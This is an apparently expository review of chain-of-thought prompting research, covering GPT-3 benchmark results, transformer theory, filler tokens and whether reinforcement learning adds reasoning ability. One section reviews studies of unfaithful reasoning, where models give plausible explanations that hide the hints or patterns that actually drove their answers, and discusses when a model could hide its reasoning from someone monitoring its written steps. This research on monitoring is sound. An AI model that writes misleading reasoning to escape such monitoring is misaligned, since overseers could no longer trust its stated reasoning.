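| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, with no known reasoning problem where it helps |
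| About *n* | Anything that needs only a fixed number of possible states in memory, such as tracking five objects while people swap them |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The paper's proof of what the steps make possible assumes an idealized transformer that differs from GPT-3 in its attention, masking and normalization. The paper also notes that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical.

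In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes *T* steps can compute anything a circuit of *T* logic gates can. In their construction, each token the model writes is the output of one gate. The model computes it by looking up the gate's two inputs earlier in the text and combining them.

Another experiment tested whether steps help only because they put more information into the training data. Small transformers were trained to combine a series of rearrangements of five items. Some learned to write out each intermediate result. Others got the same intermediate results as training targets but couldn't write them down and read them back. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing, while the models that wrote steps did well. For this task, at least, the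 benefit came from reading the written results back as input.

All of these theorems describe what a transformer could do with the right weights. They don't show that training will produce those weights, or that a prompt will make a model use them. Feng and colleagues leave open how prompts trigger the steps and how well models generalize from worked solutions. Their experiments do suggest that training can produce suitable weights. On four tasks, three-layer transformers reached almost perfect accuracy after training on a million worked solutions per dataset, while models of up to five layers trained on answers alone mostly scored below 60%. But each model learned only one task, which is very different from how GPT-3 learned math.

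The theorems also concern inputs that can grow without limit, and details of the idealized model can change the result. Li and colleagues proved that if precision stays constant as inputs get longer, a transformer without steps can't always tell whether a string contains an even number of ones. If precision grows slowly with length, it can. The coin-flip test that Kojima and colleagues used is the same problem with four flips, and neither result rules out solving it without steps at that length. Even so, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, and enough steps take them beyond it.

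The theorems are hard to apply to GPT-3, mainly because the problems it was tested on were short. They don't rule out a 96-layer model multiplying 6 by 8 and subtracting 19 in one pass. Yet text-davinci-002 got only 17.7% of MultiArith right when it had to answer immediately, so its layers must have been doing far less than they could in principle.

Other models of the period also lost accuracy quickly as problems got longer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites tests from 2021 in which Codex's success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain. Codex wrote programs rather than bare answers, so these tests don't cleanly measure how much a model can compute in one pass. But the losses began after only a few operations, far below the lengths the theorems are about.

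### Familiar steps and accumulating errors

The text that models learn from may explain why even short problems are hard to answer directly. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and asked to describe the climate of France's capital. The page on France names the capital, and the page on Paris describes its climate, but few pages connect France directly to the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two associations it has seen often instead of one it has rarely seen.

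In terms of probability, suppose that the model knows *A* and has to predict *C*, and that *A* affects *C* only through *B*. Then

P(*C* | *A*) = Σ P(*C* | *B*) P(*B* | *A*), summed over every value of *B*

and the model can estimate both factors on the right well even if it never saw *A* and *C* together. Prystawski and colleagues proved that this reduces bias in a simple case, where the variables form a chain and the training data shows only neighboring pairs. For two variables that never appear together, the best model under their assumptions treats every value as equally likely. Going through the variables in between brings the estimate closer to the truth.

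They also trained transformers on artificial data about networks of 100 variables. Intermediate steps helped only when each training sample showed variables that were close together in the network. The models did about as well when they chose their own intermediate variables as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones.

School math is plausibly similar. A large collection of text will contain 6 × 8 = 48 and 48 − 19 = 29 many times, but will very rarely go straight from a problem about trays, rolls and sales to the answer 29. This would explain why writing out the steps helps even on problems short enough to solve in a single pass. It is an extrapolation, though, since Prystawski and colleagues didn't test math problems.

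Breaking a problem into familiar steps has a cost, because the model can go wrong at each one. In a simplified example, a solution takes four steps, the model gets each right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then *p*⁴:

- At 95% per step, it is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.
- At 70% per step, it is 0.70⁴, or about 24%.

If both models would get 30% by answering directly, writing out the steps raises the first model's accuracy by 51 points and lowers the second's by 6. Written steps help only when the model gets each step right more than about 74% of the time. Below that, errors accumulate, which may be part of the reason small models don't gain from written steps. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested the same cause for GPT-2's poor results with full solutions.

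Real solutions don't follow this formula exactly. Some steps are much harder than others, models sometimes recover from a mistake, and a model that is bad at single steps will probably also do worse at answering directly. Still, the formula shows roughly how sensitive overall accuracy is to accuracy on each step. If every GSM8K problem took four steps, text-davinci-002's 46.9% would correspond to about 83% per step, and LaMDA's 14.3% to about 61%.

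LaMDA's mistakes also fit the idea that many wrong answers come from a single error. Wei and colleagues read 50 of its incorrect GSM8K solutions and judged 46% almost correct, apart from an arithmetic mistake, a misplaced number or one missing step. The other 54% had serious errors in understanding or coherence, which more careful arithmetic wouldn't have fixed.

### Equations, dots and late explanations

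Wei and colleagues also tested three simpler explanations by changing what the worked examples showed. They ran the tests on LaMDA, and some also on PaLM, but none on GPT-3. The table gives LaMDA's accuracy.

| What the examples show | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 43.2% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 35.1% | 50.1% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 28.0% | 41.3% |
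| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 30.7% | 43.6% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 57.9% |

The equation-only prompt tests whether steps help only because they set out the calculation. On SVAMP, where most problems need one operation, the equation alone gave more than three quarters of the gain from full steps. On MAWPS it gave about half, and on GSM8K none. Wei and colleagues think the GSM8K problems are too hard to translate into an equation all at once. In one of them, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, taking 25% of the minutes instead of the points. It also got the arithmetic wrong, since the expression equals 9, which is coincidentally the right answer. With full steps, it worked out 4 × 1.25 = 5 and then added 4 to get 9.

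The dots test whether the model just needs more tokens, and therefore more computation, before it answers. There was one dot for each character of the equation, and the dots didn't help on any of the three tests. Under Li and colleagues' theory, this is because a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so writing one doesn't feed any result back into the bottom layer.

Putting the steps after the answer tests whether worked examples help by giving the model access to relevant knowledge. The prompt contains the same reasoning, but the model has to answer before writing any of its own. With this order, the gain almost completely disappeared. The contrast was even clearer when LaMDA was asked to join the last letters of two words, where it scored 77.5% with steps before the answer and 0% with steps after it.

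Writing out the steps, then, helped LaMDA only when the steps had meaningful content and came before the answer. The same was probably true of GPT-3, but LaMDA was much weaker on these problems, and a prompt that failed to help it might have helped a better model.

### Worked examples with wrong reasoning

The steps in the examples don't have to be correct. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the usual eight examples so that the reasoning made no sense but still ended in the right answer. In one original example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. Instead of adding 32 and 42, the rewritten solution finds that her sister has 10 more, adds 35, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39, the correct number left.

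The experiments used text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems. They also included prompts whose worked examples had valid reasoning with the parts in the wrong order, or steps unrelated to the example's question.

| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Steps in a jumbled order | 23.1% |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

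Wang and colleagues emphasize that prompts with invalid steps keep over 80% of the accuracy of prompts with valid ones. It seems fairer to measure the gain over the answer-only score, and invalid steps keep 73% of that gain. The nine-point loss is also too large to be chance, since only the valid prompt led to the right answer on 134 problems, and only the invalid prompt did on 62.

When text-davinci-002 got a problem right after seeing invalid examples, its own steps were almost always valid, so the finding doesn't show that the model's own reasoning is unimportant. The examples evidently led it to write steps that were about the question and in a sensible order, but it already knew how to reason through them. This fits with "Let's think step by step" achieving most of the gain without any examples.

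Later models seem even less affected by invalid reasoning. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with the same invalid examples. ChatGPT scored 79.2% on GSM8K and GPT-4 scored 89.5%, barely different from their scores with valid examples. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) found that on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks, examples with invalid reasoning worked almost as well as examples with valid reasoning and better than examples with only answers.

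### Meaningless text in place of steps

Researchers call dots and similar text "filler tokens". The LessWrong post *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* describes tests in which a model had to write something like "a b c d e" before it solved a math problem. The filler didn't help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

A transformer can learn to use filler, however. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small model of 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, digit by digit. It reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer but failed without them, even after five times as much training. The model can check a different pair of items at each dot, in parallel. It learned to do this only after training on solutions that divide into independent parts. Training on solutions in which later steps depend on earlier ones,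 as they usually do in human working, wasn't enough.

In theory, filler is weaker than real steps. It lets the model do more calculations in parallel but not more in sequence, so a transformer with filler is still limited to TC⁰. On a problem like the baker's, where the second calculation needs the result of the first, dots should help less than writing down 48.

Large models have since started to benefit from filler without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a post from December 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems with no written steps and 51% with filler such as "1 2 3". In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave models chains of small equations in which each value depends on the one before. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy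 from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%, but filler before the question didn't help.

To test whether the models were calculating at the filler tokens, Brauer and colleagues copied the model's internal state at those dots from one problem to another that used the same arithmetic but had a different intermediate value. On the second problem, the first problem's answer then rose from a median rank of about 236 to about 15 among the possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in only 6% of cases, so the transfer was far from complete. But changing the state only at the dots would be unlikely to favor that particular number if the state there held nothing relevant.

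When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each intermediate value appeared inside the model just before the model wrote it. With dots instead of written steps, the values appeared in order from lower to higher layers, as they do when the model answers directly, but spread over more tokens. This is roughly what the theory predicts.

Dots therefore failed to help LaMDA because of that model and its training, not because transformers in general can't use them. This doesn't mean that GPT-3's gains came from extra tokens, because the tests on GPT-3 found no benefit from filler.

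Models have also become much better at answering with no steps and no filler. The original GPT-3 got 5.2% on MATH with almost no room to write out steps. Opus 4.5 got 45% on a different and probably easier set of competition problems, but the improvement is too large for that difference to explain all of it. Opus 4.5 can evidently do more of the computation in its layers that GPT-3 had to write out.

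Models have improved faster with written reasoning than without it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of tasks that models can do without written steps, based on how long the tasks take people. This length takes about twice as long to double as the one for software tasks on which models can write out their reasoning, which doubles every 182 days. Redwood Research concludes that most gains in capability since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the two trends cover different kinds of task and the questions without steps include some factual recall.

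### Whether the steps show the model's real reasoning

When GPT-3 answered easy problems correctly, its written steps were usually sound. Kojima and colleagues checked a sample of text-davinci-002's correct MultiArith answers by hand and found sound steps in 94% of them. On other kinds of test, the final answer is not always a good guide to the reasoning. Asked where a toy car is likely to be, the model wrote that it would be in a child's room, and that a child's room is in a house. It then chose "house", but the answer key had "child's room".

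Sound steps could still be a poor account of how the model got its answer. The model might produce an answer internally and then write a plausible justification for it, which researchers call unfaithful reasoning. This probably wasn't the usual pattern on MultiArith, because text-davinci-002 could solve few of the problems without written steps. On most of the problems it solved with steps, it would have had no correct answer to justify in advance. It also sometimes added unnecessary steps and ended up with a wrong answer, which suggests that the answer depended on the written steps.

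Unfaithful reasoning is well documented on other tasks, and Brauer and colleagues review several studies of it. When Turpin and colleagues put misleading patterns into the examples in a prompt, the patterns influenced the models, but the models gave plausible explanations that didn't mention them. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models justified answers after the fact on ordinary comparison questions, even without such patterns in the prompt. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that newer reasoning models also often used hints without mentioning them, and in some settings acknowledged them less than 20% of the time.

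The risk seems lower when a model can't solve a task without writing out the steps. Emmons and colleagues, also in that review, argue that models then struggle to hide their reasoning from someone reading the steps, unless they get significant help. On GSM8K, GPT-3 was close to this. A model like Opus 4.5, which can solve many harder problems without writing anything, could more easily write steps that have little to do with how it found the answer.

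## Did the prompts reveal an ability GPT-3 already had, or add one?

A prompt doesn't change GPT-3's weights, so in one sense the model could already do everything it did after "Let's think step by step". But worked examples can contain a method that the model lacks, and written steps give it intermediate results that it didn't have when it read the question. There are three main explanations for the gain, and they predict different things:

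- Elicitation: the model already knows how to solve the problems, and the prompt gets it to do so. A phrase with no mathematics in it should then work almost as well as worked examples, and correct solutions should sometimes appear without any such phrase.
- Teaching: the examples show the model a method it didn't have. Worked examples should then do much better than the phrase, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problem, and mistakes in them should do a lot of damage.
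- Extra computation: with written steps, the model can solve problems that it can't solve in a single pass. Better prompts for direct answering should then soon stop helping, however good they are.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and Wei and colleagues relied on two in the same paper. They wrote that worked examples "readily" elicit reasoning in large enough models, and that writing out steps lets a model use more computation on problems that need it.

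### What the GPT-3 results support

For text-davinci-002, there is strong evidence that the prompts revealed an ability the model already had. The phrase "Let's think step by step" produced about 80% of the gain from eight worked examples on both MultiArith and GSM8K, although it contains no instruction in arithmetic. Kojima and colleagues argued that the phrase probes a model's reasoning more directly than worked examples do, because it gives the model nothing to learn from.

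Their results for Google's PaLM suggest that worked examples also mostly bring out an ability the model already has. With one attempt per problem, PaLM scored 43.0% on GSM8K with the phrase and 56.9% with worked examples. With voting among many solutions, the scores were 70.1% and 74.4%, so the advantage of the examples shrank from 13.9 points to 4.3. Voting can't supply a method that a model lacks, so the examples must mainly have made correct solutions more probable, and voting can partly make up for their absence.

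The case that worked examples taught the model something is stronger for the original davinci, because "Let's think step by step" helped it less than half as much as worked examples did on MultiArith. However, davinci had no instruction tuning, so it may often have failed to treat the phrase as a request to work through the problem. Examples could have fixed that without teaching it any mathematics. Giving davinci examples with invalid reasoning would be a good test, but OpenAI has withdrawn the model.

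The results also fit the extra-computation explanation. Adding more answer-only examples barely improved text-davinci-002's accuracy, so direct answering seems to have reached a limit, although a different kind of prompt might have raised that limit.

### Where elicitation and extra computation differ

Under both explanations, the model can solve the problems when it has room to write out steps. The difference is in what it can do without writing them. Suppose text-davinci-002 gets the baker's problem (6 trays of 8 rolls, minus 19) wrong when it has to answer immediately. Its layers may compute 29, but the prompt leads it to write something else. A better prompt for direct answering, or many direct attempts, should then bring out the 29. Or the layers may never get as far as subtracting 19 from 48. In that case no prompt for direct answering will work reliably, and the ability belongs to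 the model together with its written steps. For a problem this short, the theorems about transformers don't rule out either explanation.

The difference hardly matters in ordinary use, where the model can write out its steps, but it matters to someone who monitors the model by reading those steps.

### Ability depends on the budget

Whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets, how much it may write, which tools it has and how much help it receives. Together these are its budget. The table shows how text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K changes with the budget.

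| Room for working | Attempts | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None | 10.4% |
| None | 1 | Eight, answers only | 15.6% |
| Up to 128 tokens | 1 | None, only the phrase | 40.7% |
| Full solution | 1 | Eight, with steps | 46.9% |
| Full solution, with a calculator | 1 | Eight, with steps | 49.6% |
| Full solution | 50, with voting | Eight, with about nine steps each | 72.6% |

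All of these are valid measurements of the same model. Whether it could do grade-school math depends on which row is meant and how reliable it has to be. How many attempts to allow depends on the use. Many attempts make sense if a program can check each answer, as with computer code that has tests. If nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, accuracy on a single attempt or after a vote is a better guide.

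The help a prompt gives needs the strictest limit, because a model could simply copy a solution that the prompt contains. A reasonable rule is that someone must be able to write the prompt without solving the problem. "Let's think step by step" meets this rule, since a program adds the same words to every question. Even choosing the best of 16 phrases by their scores on the test conveys at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits about the test. Supplying the answers to 600 problems would take about 600 × log₂ 100 ≈ 4,000 bits if each answer were a two-digit number.

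Worked examples also meet the rule, because the same eight precede all 1,319 GSM8K questions and can't contain their answers. But they can contain a method, so they could still teach it to the model. Having a person break down each problem for the model, as in one of the least-to-most experiments, violates the rule.

### Step-by-step answers without a prompt for them

If a model already knows how to solve a problem in steps, it should sometimes do so without being asked. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, tested this on several models, though not on GPT-3. Their prompt contained only the question, with the letters Q and A to mark where the answer should start. The method, called chain-of-thought decoding, has three steps:

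1. Instead of taking only the most probable first token, a program takes the ten most probable ones.
2. From each of these, the model continues with greedy decoding, which gives ten different responses.
3. The program picks the response in which the model is most confident of its final answer.

Confidence here is the average difference between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, taken over the *n* tokens of the answer:

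Δ = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

In one problem, glasses cost $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price, and Kylar wants to buy 16. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM 2-L answered $60, with a confidence of 0.029. Three of the other responses that Wang and Zhou list also gave $60 directly. But a response that began "We can calculate" multiplied 16 × 5 to get 80, subtracted 40% of the price of eight glasses and got the correct answer, $64, with a confidence of 0.994.

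The table gives accuracies on GSM8K for PaLM 2-L and Mistral-7B, a much smaller open model.

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Voting over ten ordinary samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| The same prompt, voting over ten samples | 39.4% | 85.3% |

Chain-of-thought decoding produced 28.4 of the 40.3 points that the prompt added for PaLM 2-L, and it did better than the prompt for Mistral-7B. These results are good evidence that prompts reveal an ability the model already has, because the method supplies no mathematics and doesn't ask for steps.

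The method does get more attempts than a single greedy answer, and its accuracy depends heavily on the rule for choosing among them. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, greedy decoding scored 44%. Choosing the response to which PaLM 2-L assigned the highest probability scored 37%, while choosing by confidence in the answer scored 72%. The model could write the solutions, but ordinary sampling produced few of them because the model nearly always started with a direct answer.

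Wang and Zhou also found tasks where worked examples do seem to teach the model a method. On artificial puzzles, PaLM 2-L's alternative responses contained correct steps when the solution took one or two steps, but the model struggled with three or more. Chain-of-thought decoding raised accuracy from 70% to 94% on problems with two coin flips, but only from 48% to 55%, not far above guessing, on problems with four. On a puzzle about who is lying, the usual worked examples show how to track each person's truthfulness one statement at a time, and the model mostly imitated that procedure. School math is far more common in training text than such puzzles, so the model is less likely to need worked examples to teach it a method there.

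### Success over many attempts

Another way to look for an existing ability is to let the model attempt each problem many times. The measure is called pass@*k*, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If it has a probability *p* of solving a particular problem on each attempt, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, but its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A single attempt would almost always fail, suggesting that the model can't solve the problem, even though a hundred attempts would usually include at least one correct solution.

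A model's average accuracy on a test doesn't determine how many of the problems it can solve when given several attempts at each. For example, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 120 problems from AIME, an American high school math competition. It got 10.3% right on average. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 82% of them at least once in 16 attempts. It actually solved 31%, because it often solved some problems and almost never solved others.

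The usual objection to pass@*k* is that it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Guessing can also distort comparisons between models, because a model whose answers vary more will get more problems right by luck.

To check for guessing, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read a model's correct solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time. At least one solution was sound for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems, and for 5 of 6 problems on AIME. Guessing therefore seems to be a small problem on GSM8K, but six problems are too few to say much about AIME.

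A high pass@*k* doesn't mean a model can give the right answer when asked, because somebody still has to recognize that answer among the wrong ones. *k* also can't be too large, because even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues point out.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

The same dispute has arisen over reasoning models, where researchers have much better evidence. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the ones that reach the right answer more probable. Unlike a prompt, this training changes the model's weights, but it could still do little more than make the model produce solutions it could already find more often.

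Yue and colleagues concluded that this is mostly what happens. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on six math tests. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models (the versions from before this training) overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Coding tests showed the same pattern, which is important because they are nearly impossible to pass by guessing.

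A made-up example with two problems shows how both results can be true at once.

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Training has made the model five times as accurate on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two AIME problems. Distillation, which is fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, raised the score at every number of attempts, so it did seem to add ability.

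#### The case that training adds something

By contrast, Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve if training continues long enough. Later work suggests that a falling pass@256 can hide such gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, so that the model no longer solves some other problems.

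They then followed individual problems during training. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

This is good evidence that the total can be misleading, but it doesn't prove that the new solutions were beyond the base model. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Some of the problems that became solvable may have been very hard for the base model rather than impossible.

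Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. In their experiments, training on hard problems did the most to widen the range of problems a model could solve, but prolonged training on them made it forget easier ones. A base model that is bad at a kind of task has little to forget, so the gains are visible. Base models are already strong in mathematics, so the losses there can cancel out the gains. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, takes the similar view that the result depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task.

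Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making a model better at the small steps that make up long solutions. Because errors accumulate, raising a model's accuracy per step from 70% to 95% raises its success rate on a 20-step problem from about one in 1,250 attempts to more than one in three. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now often solve a problem it almost always failed before, so the change could correctly be described as either a new ability or an improvement in existing ones.

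#### Getting the gain without the training

If the base model already has the ability, there should be a way to bring it out without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by changing how they sampled the model's answers. The model writes part of a solution, then rewrites it from a random point, and the program uses the model's probabilities to decide which version to keep. This favors solutions to which the model assigns a high probability as a whole. With their settings, a solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

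On 500 problems from the MATH test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with this method, and 78.5% with reinforcement learning. The method used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but no training, examples or correct answers. Most of its improvement came from lowering the sampling temperature, which alone raised the score to 69.0%.

This probably helps explain why Zhang and colleagues got a much weaker result. Their base models already sampled at a fairly low temperature, and the method recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on the same 500 problems. On the harder AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement.

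Zhang and colleagues also tried something closer to "Let's think step by step". Their trained model nearly always began its solutions with "Alright", so they made the base model begin with that word too. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training. They then used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain.

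The solutions averaged over 6,000 tokens, so the 4% meant that the base model got about 250 tokens of help from a better model on each one. That is far more help than a fixed prompt can supply, and fixed rules couldn't replace it. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain points, as the trained model often does, lowered accuracy to 4.5%. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained one. Zhang and colleagues say that this doesn't show whether training created solutions that the base model couldn't have found.

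Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues intervened inside the model instead, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). In each reasoning model, they identified between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a change to the base model's internal state that produced it. The reasoning model determined which change was applied and when. On three math tests, this recovered about 76% of the reasoning model's gain over the base model for models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% for distilled models. Random changes of the same size made the base model worse, so the improvement depended on the particular changes used.

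Their conclusion, that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, fits these results well. But the ability to reason arguably includes checking results at the right time, and here that timing came from the trained model. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could be due to limits of the method. In a different kind of test, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed which outputs a model gave, but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

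Reinforcement learning on familiar mathematics seems mostly to make existing solutions more reliable, though it also adds some ability on problems that the base model almost never solves. This makes it more plausible that a prompt alone did the same for GPT-3, but it isn't direct evidence, because the models in these studies are much newer and better at math. On AIME, the opening phrase "Alright" produced about a third of the gain from training, while on school problems "Let's think step by step" produced about four fifths of the gain from worked examples. So on easy problems, GPT-3's main difficulty was probably starting to write out steps at all. On hard ones, a model also has to make many good choices along the way.

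### How much of GPT-3's gain was already there?

For text-davinci-002, at least about three quarters of the gain from worked examples seems to come from drawing out an ability the model already had. The phrase alone produced 77% to 81% of the gain, depending on the test and the wording of the answer cue, and examples with invalid reasoning produced 73% of it on GSM8K. With correct worked examples, the model scored 8 or 9 points higher on GSM8K than with the phrase or the invalid examples, which is roughly the most that teaching could have contributed. Teaching may have contributed much less, because good examples also stop the model from restating the question or continuing past the right answer.

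For davinci, the range is much wider. The phrase produced 38% of the gain from worked examples on MultiArith. The examples could have produced the rest by teaching the model, by eliciting ability that the phrase didn't, or both. Elicitation could therefore account for anywhere from 38% to 100% of the gain, and the evidence doesn't favor any particular number in that range.

Written steps give a model extra computation even if they draw on an ability it already had, so how much of the gain depended on that computation is a separate question. Worked examples raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on MultiArith by 75 points. Answer-only examples raised it by 16, and the other 59 points appeared only with written steps. A better prompt for direct answering might have let the model solve some of those problems too, so 59 points is an upper estimate of what the steps made possible.

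OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 partly on outputs from earlier models, which is closer to distillation than to reinforcement learning. So fine-tuning, rather than training on ordinary text, may have added some of the ability that the prompt later brought out.

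## Which tasks and models gain from step-by-step prompting?

In 2022, only large models did better on GSM8K when they wrote out the steps. Wei and colleagues gave eight worked examples to four GPT-3 models, and the three smallest did worse than with examples that showed only the answers.

| Model | Presumed parameters | Few-shot | Few-shot chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
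| text-babbage-001 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |

The small models copied the style of the examples but not the reasoning. They wrote fluent but illogical steps, and they often repeated themselves or never gave an answer that a program could extract.

The table probably exaggerates the effect of size, because the largest model is also a later version than the other three. The original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 probably scored only about 15% on GSM8K with worked examples, so newer training may explain much of the jump in the last row.

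Results from Google's PaLM models suggest that the size a model needs to benefit from step-by-step prompting also depends on the test. Wei and colleagues put this threshold at around 100 billion parameters, but step-by-step prompting raised the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 9.6% to 29.9%. On MultiArith, which is easier, it raised even the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's accuracy from 4.2% to 15.8%, although that model's GSM8K score fell slightly.

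### Was the jump sudden?

Wei and colleagues called the benefit "emergent", meaning that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from small models. Someone who had seen only the first three rows of the table would have expected written steps to lower accuracy at any model size.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" examines 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to see what improves with size. The model misunderstood the problem in 20, left out one step in 18, and made other errors in 7. The 540-billion-parameter version corrected a substantial share of each kind. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24, while the larger one converted the length to 48 inches and got 8.

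The main objection to calling this emergent is that a sudden jump in a score doesn't require a sudden change in the model. GSM8K gives credit only for a correct final answer, so a model that gets most of the steps right can still score close to zero. If every problem took four steps and any mistake ruined the answer, the scores with worked examples would correspond to these accuracies per step:

| Parameters | GSM8K accuracy | Implied accuracy per step |
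|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.5% | 27% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.5% | 27% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.4% | 39% |
| 175 billion | 46.9% | 83% |

The last column rises much more slowly. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got 4.0% of problems right by answering directly. Writing out four steps would beat that only if the model got each step right more than about 45% of the time.

A crude extrapolation gives the objection some support. If per-step accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of model size as it did between the second and third models, it would reach about 65% at 175 billion parameters, enough to solve 18% of problems. This is far below text-davinci-002's 46.9%, but close to the roughly 15% that the original GPT-3 probably scored. Two points are very weak evidence of a trend, and real problems vary in length. Still, the calculation suggests that the benefit could have come from gradual improvement,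 although the jump in the score was real and mattered to anyone who wanted correct answers.

Small models have since passed the threshold. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested Mathstral-7B, a 2024 model tuned by its developer for mathematical reasoning. It scored 83.8% on GSM8K when given only the question, while text-curie-001, which is about the same size, had scored 2.4% even with worked examples. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so Mathstral may have seen some of the problems in training, but that seems unlikely to explain an 81-point difference. The 2022 threshold evidently applied to models trained as they were at that time, not to all models of a given size.

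### Tasks that gained little in 2022

Even text-davinci-002 did not benefit from step-by-step prompting on some tasks. On SingleOp, a set of word problems that each take only one step, its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.8%.

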